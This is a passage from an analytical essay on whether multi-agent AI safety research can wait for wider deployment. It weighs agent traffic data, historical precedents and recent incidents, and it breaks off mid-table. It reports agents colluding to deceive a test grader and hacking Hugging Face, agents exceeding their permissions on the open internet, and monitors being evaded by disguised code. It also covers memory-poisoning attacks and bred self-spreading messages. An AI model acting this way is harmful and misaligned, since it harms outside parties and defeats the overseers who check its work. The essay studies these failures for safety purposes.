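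A single product caused much of the autumn's growth. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that works from its own virtual machine in the cloud, and by October it was sending 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded. Without Muse, October's total would still have been about three times August's. A product's share can also fall quickly. Perplexity's Comet sent 41% of agent requests in August and 3.6% in October, partly because its own traffic fell by about 30% and partly because its rivals' traffic grew. A few months of data from one company's customers can't establish a steady rate of growth.

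Most of these agents look things up and do not buy anything. In October, 85% of their requests on sites that HUMAN protects went to product and search pages, and 1.9% went to checkout and payment pages, down from 2.4% in September. Because total requests grew 2.6-fold over that month, the number going to checkout and payment pages still roughly doubled. HUMAN recorded which pages agents reached, not whether they placed orders, so purchases may not have doubled. In a sample of Muse's traffic, DataDome found that 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and four-fifths of those requests went to forms.

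People also seem to start most of this activity themselves. DataDome found that the daily pattern of Muse's traffic matched users' habits better than a crawler's schedule. If someone sends an agent to compare trainers on her lunch break, the agent takes several steps by itself, but she will probably see the result before any money is spent.

All these counts may be too low, because an agent that works through an ordinary browser can look like the person who owns it. Meta tells Muse's users that Muse's browsing will appear to websites as their own activity. Search Engine Journal's list of crawlers includes daily visits to its own site, but the entry for the agent that browses on Anthropic's servers is "not measured".

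### Do agents that meet usually share a principal?

The funders behind the joint call of June 2026 wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* that most deployments at the time involved teams of agents organised by one principal, and that systems with agents from many principals were only beginning to appear.

The data from October and November fit this description. In Packer's sample, agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors, or about 20,000 visits in 30 days. Anthropic had more agents than that running at the same moment on one internal platform. The comparison is loose, since Packer's customers are a small part of the web and a visit is not the same as a running agent, but only a very large correction would reverse it. If 1,000 visitors who were not bots tried to buy the same concert tickets, and agents were as common among them as in Packer's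 sample, three or four would be agents. The number could be higher, because people have more reason to send an agent when speed matters.

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* still described complex interactions between different actors' systems as coming soon. This is significant because the foundation funds work on these interactions and has no motive to play them down.

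Even so, the web figures could understate how often agents of different principals meet, because they count a website's visitors but not the site's own agent. When a customer's agent asks a shop's agent for a refund, two agents with opposed interests are negotiating, but a detection company detects at most one of them. The figures also miss petrol stations' pricing software, because two stations' programs can interact without visiting each other's websites.

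Far fewer companies supply agents than there are principals using them. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of October's agent requests in HUMAN's data. Two strangers who send agents after the same hotel room are separate principals, but both agents may well be copies of Meta's Muse. Neither user can change the other's agent, but Meta can presumably change both. This concentration makes some problems easier to correct than they would be with hundreds of developers, but it also makes many agents more likely to fail at once.

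A team of agents with a single principal can also affect outsiders. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page used by people outside the company.

### Which thresholds have agents crossed?

People who favour waiting for scale have not agreed on a number that would end the wait. Inside the leading AI developers, it is hard to think of a reasonable number that agents have not already passed. Tens of thousands run at once, some work in teams on software that millions of people use, and automatic systems do most of the step-by-step checking. Contrary to the argument for waiting, these conditions already occur together at those companies, though not at most others. Among firms with revenue below $1 billion, fewer than a quarter are scaling agents at all, and that share did not grow in a year.

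Agents that act for members of the public have not reached a comparable scale. In the best available sample, they make up less than one per cent of visitors, and few of them reach a payment page. As of November 2026, large open markets of agents probably do not exist yet.

Several of the quantities that matter most seem to have no public count, including how often agents of different principals deal with each other, how many separate principals are involved, how much money agents commit, and how long users leave them unsupervised. The Cooperative AI Foundation's proposals from September would supply some of this data. They call for standard identifiers for agents, registries of models, continuous monitoring, and a way to report incidents. With identifiers, a shop could tell whose agent was negotiating with its own instead of having to guess from the agent's behavior.

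## Can the work wait until agents are deployed at scale?

Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun gives some support to waiting for scale. When his copies of Claude got in each other's way, he stopped them and changed how they worked, and he didn't need a theory of miscoordination. A researcher who had tried two years earlier to predict how teams of coding agents would fail might have worked on a problem that never arose.

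People who favour waiting generalise from experiences like his. Engineers who run real systems learn which failures matter, while a researcher who works in advance has to guess. The early failures do little harm, and people can undo most of it. A company whose agents break things also loses money until it fixes the agents, so somebody will do the work without a grant or a regulator. If all of this is true, early research on interaction risks mostly produces knowledge that will soon be easy to get.

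Programs that react to each other have traded shares and set prices for years, so there is some history to check this against.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points. It then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010), a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye.

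The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares. It starts with an investor who used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the American stock market, to protect a holding of shares. According to WatersTechnology's summary, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

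The buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs hold a contract briefly before selling it, often to each other. Their trades raised the volume, and the selling program sold faster in response. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a program set to sell 9% of the volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even if most of the extra trades are the same contracts being resold. As prices fell, many firms stopped trading, which left so few buyers that some shares sold at absurd prices. The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's safety mechanism halted trading there for five seconds.

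A test of the selling program alone would have shown that it sold at the rate its owner had chosen. The crash came from how the programs affected each other, so it is a clear case of an interaction risk.

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, use the crash to argue against waiting. In *Before It's Too Late* (October 2025), they write that the chance to make sure people deploy agents responsibly might soon close. They put the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion, but most prices recovered the same afternoon, so nearly all of that was a paper loss that lasted minutes. The people who really lost money sold near the bottom, in trades that the exchanges let stand.

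The regulators' response to the crash favours waiting. Their staff published preliminary findings after twelve days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share if its price moves by 10% or more within five minutes. In September the SEC extended them to all the shares in the Russell 1000, an index of large companies. Regulators published the full official report at the end of that month, more than three months after they had put a remedy in place.

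That remedy was a stopgap, because circuit breakers stop trading only after a price has already jumped. Their replacement prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, but the SEC didn't approve it until 31 May 2012, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). Retirement Income Journal gives February 2013 as the deadline for installing it, 33 months after the crash. If another crash had done permanent damage in the meantime, the five weeks it took to get circuit breakers would have been the wrong measure of how quickly regulators fixed the problem.

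The first repair was quick because everybody could see the crash, exchanges had records of every trade, and most trading firms wanted a market that didn't collapse. A single regulator, the SEC, also had authority over all the exchanges. The law firm White & Case notes that the exchanges filed the new rules at the SEC's behest, and that the rules paused trading in a share on every exchange at once. If each exchange had decided for itself whether to pause, traders could have moved to one that stayed open.

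In 2010, regulators could also adapt an idea that everyone in the business already understood, because American exchanges had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. The episode shows how well people can respond to a surprise when the tool they need already exists.

### Petrol prices

Petrol stations are a less encouraging case. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the German market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (first released in 2020). Pricing software had become widely available to German stations in 2017, but nobody outside the industry knew which stations used it.

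The four economists inferred which stations had adopted the software from abrupt changes in how often a station adjusted its price, how large the adjustments were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these changed at around the same time.

Stations that buy such software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they already expect higher profits. The economists therefore used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. A decision at a brand's headquarters affects a station's software but probably has little to do with local competition.

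In the 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised margins (the difference between retail price and wholesale cost) by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28%, beginning only about a year after the second station adopted.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software just helps stations run better, because a station without competitors should then benefit too. It is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The evidence is still indirect. The economists could not inspect the software, and they may have misclassified some stations.

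The first evidence of the software's effect came three years after the software spread, and the study did not appear in an academic journal until 2024. The delay would probably have been longer in most other markets, because the study depended on records of price changes, which German stations have had to report to the competition authority since 2013.

The harm is easy to miss. A 28% rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre is a little over 2 cents, and petrol prices often move by more than that in a day. Drivers can't see what they would have paid if the programs had competed. The stations can see their profits, but higher profits give them no reason to replace the software. Competition law also helps little, because it mainly prohibits agreements between companies, and two programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

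So the argument for waiting holds for the flash crash but is weak for the petrol case, where the fault made firms money. Each driver loses only a small amount, but nobody will refund it.

The petrol case also casts doubt on the idea that interaction risks become serious only when many agents meet, because the largest effect in the study came from pairs of programs. A market of this kind can have the problem in every town while staying far below any plausible threshold for "deployment at scale".

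### Two protocols that spread within months

A slow response does more harm if what needs fixing becomes harder to change in the meantime, as Collingridge warned. Shared protocols are a likely example because their value comes from everybody using the same one. Two such protocols have become important for agents.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It standardises how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. Without a standard, each application needs its own connector for each tool, so 10 applications and 100 tools need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool has to implement the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

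In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for how agents interact. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, track the task's progress and receive the result, and neither has to reveal its internal workings. Unlike MCP, which is useful even to an agent that works alone, A2A is designed for interaction between agents, including those of different companies.

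Both protocols spread fast. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would support MCP too. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available. A2A began with more than 50 partner organisations and had more than 150 by the end of July 2025.

Some security features came after the protocols' release. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server on the internet to check whether a program had permission to use it. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. A revision in June made it harder for a malicious server to misuse a permission that a user had granted for a different server. A2A supported ordinary web logins from the start, and in July 2025 its developers added a way to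 sign an agent's card, so that readers can tell if somebody has altered it.

This appears to be a successful repair. MCP's developers corrected a serious omission after about four months, while the protocol was gaining users, so lock-in had not made the correction impossible. A few companies controlled each specification at the time, they could see the fault, and customers who worried about security gave them a commercial reason to act. Conditions were similar after the flash crash.

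But a new version of a specification changes only a document. Developers still have to update their existing servers, and both MCP's permission checks and A2A's signatures are optional. We therefore can't infer much about how many running systems use a security feature from the date it was added to the protocol. If most old servers never adopt the new checks, the design is fixed in practice even though the specification can still be revised.

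The omissions that matter most for multi-principal systems are also harder to fix than a missing login. A valid signature on a card shows who published it, but not whose interests the agent serves in a negotiation, whether it will keep a promise, or who pays if it breaks one. In September 2026, almost two years after MCP appeared, the Cooperative AI Foundation was still calling for standard identifiers for agents. Adding such features later may well be possible, but a company that profits from anonymity may refuse to adopt them.

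The protocols therefore give limited support to both sides. They show that developers can add conventional security to a young standard within months, but not yet that anyone can add features that require competitors to trust each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' actions from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of their messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

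In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text known as a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had no chance of succeeding, because 30% to 40% of the programs probably can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

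The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. They soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

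The agents were well organised, although nobody had set them up as a group. One agent with a large budget of running time sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from it, sometimes through intermediaries. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the job, and some acted as coordinators. They named owners for shared files and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop each other from acting.

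Some agents with little running time left also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. If a volunteer hesitated, others sometimes pressed it. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment tried to put it off, until another told it that the information would save hundreds.

They also interfered with each other's work, much as Sumner's agents did. One found that something it had asked others to leave alone had been overwritten. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one then acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so adding signatures did not by itself make the system secure.

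All these agents worked for OpenAI, so this was collusion in a single-principal system, although most of the damage fell on an outsider.

### A smaller case in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related problem in its own tests two weeks later. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions on the open internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

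One agent carried out most of these actions in a sustained effort that included inventing people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer refused. But agents also interacted across runs. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts.

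This is much weaker evidence of group behaviour than the OpenAI case, since there was no division of labour on a comparable scale. AISI also warns that it can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. But the case involved a different developer's model and a different tester, which makes it harder to attribute coordination across separate tests to something peculiar to OpenAI.

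### Was it already too late to wait?

Both incidents happened during testing. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have appeared in any count of deployed agents. It would not have appeared in a count of multi-agent systems either, because each agent was nominally working alone. Someone who was waiting for agents to interact at scale would have seen no reason to start work before the attack.

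Tens of thousands of agents running at once inside a company could reasonably count as deployment at scale already. If so, at least the teams inside AI developers should have stopped waiting earlier.

The incident also tests the claim that people will have enough warning. OpenAI did have warnings, as these dates from the two reports show.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
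| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests on a rebuilt system, and agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion |
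| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own agents |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |

The first warning sign came about ten weeks before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Their fix for the fault they could see incidentally erased the old message board, and agents built another within about a day.

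This is a serious problem for the idea that real systems show engineers which failures matter. The engineers saw the system fail but took the failure for an ordinary security problem. To recognise it as collusion, somebody had to know to look for collusion between supposedly separate agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

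Once the attack was under way, there was very little time to respond. On 11 July the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, with most of the rise happening within hours. A response that takes five weeks, as the circuit breakers did, is useless against an attack that fast unless the harm can be undone.

### The case that single-agent work would have been enough

A good reply in favor of waiting is that if the members of a group were misbehaving before they met, the remedy may be to stop individual agents from cheating. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson concedes in his reading of the incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation. He nevertheless regards the incidents as evidence of neglected multi-agent risks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI itself called the incident a failure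 of alignment as much as of security.

The figures fit this view quite well. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. The nine in ten were agents that had already gone looking for a way around the rules, so it would be wrong to conclude that nine in ten agents in general will join an attack if they hear about one.

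Wijk and colleagues also had transcripts analysed for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the grader, and only 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. The categories overlap because an agent could have several motives, but most of these agents seem to have joined at least partly for the sake of their own task.

OpenAI adds that it had not switched on its usual protections. It says the monitoring it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If OpenAI is right, it needed to apply methods it already had, and a research programme on groups of agents would have made little difference. However, the monitoring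 system it describes is a later one than was available in July, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that the problem is under control.

Still, cheating by individuals explains only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several technical milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This fits the definition of an interaction risk, because a tester who examined one agent would have discovered that it cheated but would not have discovered a campaign against another company.

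The agents also influenced each other's decisions. OpenAI describes one that recognised it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. In another case, an agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

The influence occasionally worked in the other direction. Some agents saw what was happening on the board and left. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the plan when another objected that it would be manipulative. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

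It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the individual agents and how much from the group. The cleanest test would be to run the same agents on the same impossible tasks with and without a message board and compare their behavior. This would be multi-agent safety research, and researchers could do it without waiting for wider deployment.

The investigators' conclusions need some caution too. They had six days to review an enormous quantity of text, so they relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The group may have been less impressive, or its motives less innocent, than the transcripts made it seem.

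### How good was the repair?

Events after the attack fit the case for waiting much better. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, let outsiders investigate and published a detailed account. It paused some of its training, held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to safety work. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless the most serious alerts can be shown to be false within 30 minutes. AISI responded even faster, stopping its tests within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

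The harm also seems to have been limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data, and AISI has found no real-world harm from its own case. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. But the harm was limited partly because the agents happened to be pursuing a better score on a test.

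Three of the four lessons Anderson draws from the incidents bear on whether it is safe to learn from such failures as they happen. He thinks that copies of one model are likely to go wrong together, because whatever misleads one copy in a given situation will often mislead the rest. Even an early failure could therefore be large. The rush to join on 11 July supports him, but only for agents that were already cheating.

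He also expects rogue groups to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent can often achieve a modest aim alone, but it needs help with a large one and so has more reason to recruit. And if a company keeps removing the groups it notices, the remaining ones will be persistent and well hidden. Anderson admits that the evidence is mixed, since the agents at OpenAI never developed a goal beyond their test. The return of the message board in July is also weak evidence for his point about removal. The agent that set up the new board didn't know of an earlier one, so the same model seems to have had the same idea again, rather than a group having survived removal.

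His last lesson, that a remedy for one kind of failure can cause another, is the most awkward for anyone who relies on companies to fix what breaks. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, an understandable response to what happened. Anthropic had earlier trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between rival vending businesses, Claude then lied, formed cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed this training. Anthropic could correct its mistake because somebody had built a test with several competing agents. Without such a test, a company might stop its own agents from colluding but make them more ruthless when they negotiate with other companies' agents.

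The investigation was also quick because OpenAI was the only principal, so it could stop every agent, withdraw the model and hand over the transcripts. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to a few hundred companies, each company would have held only part of the record and had its own reasons not to share it. Investigators would have been closer to the position of the economists who studied German petrol stations, who had to infer from prices which stations were using the software.

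## Is the work harder now than it will be later?

In 2023, nobody could have rehearsed the attack on Hugging Face, because no model of the time could have carried it out. According to the argument from tractability, today's agents are likewise poor substitutes for the ones that will matter most. Groups of agents may also behave chaotically, so that a small change in one agent's instructions changes what the whole group does. Researchers who wait may have the real agents to study and better tools, perhaps including AI systems that do much of the research.

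Soto wants the work to start now, but he has also listed reasons it might fail. His biggest worry in 2024 was that results from short, simple laboratory experiments would not carry over to the real world. He added five other obstacles: computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run, realistic experiments may be unsafe, researchers may be unable to evaluate everything the agents do, the experiments may produce few new insights, and there may be a fundamental barrier nobody has noticed. He thought only trying would show how serious these obstacles were, and researchers have now been trying for two years.

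### From small games to working agents

Melting Pot, which the AI company DeepMind released in 2021, was a collection of simple two-dimensional games. Researchers trained small agents to pick apples without exhausting the orchard, for example, or to share the job of cleaning a river. They then tested the agents with partners they had not trained with. A researcher could run a game many times and measure the result by the score, but the agents couldn't talk and had been trained on nothing outside the game.

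Concordia, released in 2023 by some of the same researchers, used language models instead. Each model plays a character, and another model acts as game master, describing what happens when a character acts. This allows almost any situation that people can describe, but the world contains only the detail that the game master generates.

More recent experiments give language models real tools. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, which started with four agents. Each had its own virtual computer and memory files, and they used a group chat, email and shared documents to work towards a common goal. Agents in such experiments are much more like the ones people deploy, but their behaviour is harder to explain.

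### Computing power

A group of agents can start from an enormous number of situations, and Soto expected researchers to be able to try very few of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an idea of what a wealthy developer can now afford.

In one of its experiments, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. Each had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different target language. The researchers did not tell the copies about each other. They watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model, for up to 1,440 hours of agent work per model. They based the design on behaviour they had seen in real deployments.

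All the tested models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and fought back. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would treat it as that agent's own program.

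How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, and a settlement by force if one locked the others out. Sometimes all but one agent gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

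The 98% figure slightly overstates how well the agents did, because in some of those runs one agent locked out the others before restoring their access. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up what their users had asked for. A truce ends the fighting, but a user whose agent conceded might not be pleased. This matters more if the users are different companies than if they are colleagues who can talk it over.

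Computing power has therefore become less of an obstacle, at least for developers. Soto had predicted that developers might be the best placed, or the only ones able, to run such experiments. He also expected experiments to grow faster than society's use of agents in the near term. That now looks doubtful, because the largest teams in Anthropic's experiments had 80 agents, while about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. Other researchers have simulated much larger populations, but with agents that do much less.

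### Realism against safety

Some features of the real world, such as access to the internet, are hard to imitate in a laboratory and risky to provide. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that provided many of them. It ran six agents for two weeks, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations. It could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. The agents talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner, but twenty researchers could approach the agents, and the organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break things.

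The researchers often succeeded. The agent Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher got Ash to delete its own memory and instruction files by taking its owner's name and opening a new private chat. The same trick had failed in the channel where Ash had already interacted with the researcher.

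Some failures involved several agents. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages, and they kept talking for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. But they had no reason to stop, and they began to design a coordination protocol that nobody had requested.

In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the chat server and store a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added invented holidays on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the constitution with another agent unprompted.

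Contact between agents sometimes helped. One researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file; Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the agents discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to be more careful.

Shapira and colleagues give no failure rates because they were trying to show that such failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling software meant to let agents act on their own often failed. Most of the failures they describe began with a person manipulating a single agent. The study is therefore better evidence about the security of individual agents than about groups.

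It also shows how hard it is to keep a realistic experiment inside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Ash posted about its activities and named six researchers without their consent. An agent from outside the laboratory then accused Ash of stealing a password and put it on a list of "arrests".

That was harmless, but the attack on Hugging Face also began as a test. This obstacle has become more serious as agents have become more capable, and there is little reason to expect the trend to reverse. Researchers who wait will have more realistic agents to study, but connecting those agents to anything real will be more dangerous, so experiments of this kind may well be easier to run now.

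### Reading what the agents did

Agents produce far more text than researchers can read, and people misinterpret even short exchanges. Before the nine-day conversation, the owner of two of the agents panicked and shut one down because they seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Language models can now do much of the reading. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one passes it on. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them instructions designed to spread a belief. The belief could be benign, such as a love of whales, or harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate people. To find out which other agents had adopted it, the researchers had a model grade the notes that each agent left in its memory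 file, because judging whole transcripts or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisy results.

Copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model spread the harmful belief about AI to one another, but copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. The benign beliefs spread more widely. Even among copies of Gemini that had adopted the harmful belief, seriously harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud service that hosted it.

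In another setting, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent carrying the idea converts a fraction p of the agents it meets, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others. The researchers used messages that made agents take an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. Agents that had copied such a message into their standing instructions converted 55% of the agents they met. Since 1/0.55 is about 1.8, two meetings per agent would be enough for exponential spread. When agents had saved the message in some other file, the rate fell to 17%, and each agent would have needed about six meetings.

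These rates come from messages that the researchers had bred for infectiousness. They had a language model write many versions, kept the ones that spread best and had the model alter those again. But a short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all infection, even when the researchers bred new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their instructions.

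Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, which is some of the best evidence for waiting. If a one-paragraph warning can prevent a problem, developers can add it when they need it. But somebody has to discover that the warning works, and in these tests it was usually in place before the agents encountered the idea. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) treats prevention and later correction as separate things to test. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect correction to be harder, because owners might have to reset most of the infected agents at once to prevent reinfection.

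Anderson also accepts that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to mitigate, but he adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in practice. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to this doubt. The agents on OpenAI's message board were already trying to get past a grader, so the messages they read there were useful to them in a way that a message about whales is not useful to a coding agent.

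Automatic readers have made large experiments possible, but they also introduce errors. The model that helped Wijk and colleagues tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and a grader that does this could make a group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. A researcher would have to read a good sample of the transcripts to notice.

### Few surprises, and no barrier yet

Soto expected experiments to produce small adjustments to existing beliefs more often than considerations nobody had thought of. He seems to have been mostly right, since the experiments have mostly added detail to existing ideas. Anderson points out that researchers had already described rogue groups of agents, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts, before the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

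Anthropic tested whether an agent could notice that one of its four sources was lying, which it could do by comparing their reports. It also tested groups in which the facts everyone knew favoured the wrong choice, while individual agents held facts that favoured the right one. An agent that trusts others too easily will fail the first test, and one that ignores a lone dissenter will fail the second. Agents therefore need to learn whom to trust and when, because making them more or less trusting overall would improve one result and worsen the other.

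No fundamental barrier has appeared so far. One possible barrier Soto raised was that groups of agents might be too chaotic to say anything significant about. With copies of one model, the difficulty is sometimes that they act too much alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared codebase. In another, the agents all flooded a shared system that had limited capacity, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different developers. Outcomes can still be unpredictable when agents are similar, as the fights over the Python program ended differently from one run to the next.

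Soto's main worry, about whether results carry over, is still unresolved. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) call validation the central problem for simulations of this kind and recommend comparing every laboratory result with data from deployed systems. Few researchers have done this, but Papadopoulos and colleagues are an exception. They built a private copy of Moltbook and couldn't breed a message that spread there by itself. They then searched the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such messages, none very successful. One agreement doesn't prove much, but it shows that such checks are possible.

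The worry is much less serious for agents that work for one principal, because a developer can test how its coding agents behave as a team by using the same agents and tools on the same sort of project. Laboratory tests are less realistic when the agents serve different principals. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were all Claudes, with no reputation or money of their own to lose. Waiting would help if companies began to let their agents deal with each other and published the results, but a company that benefits from those dealings may prefer to keep the records private.

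### Findings that expire

The best argument for deferral is that the experiments' results change so much from one model to the next. These are some of Anthropic's figures.

| Test | Weaker results | Mythos 5 |
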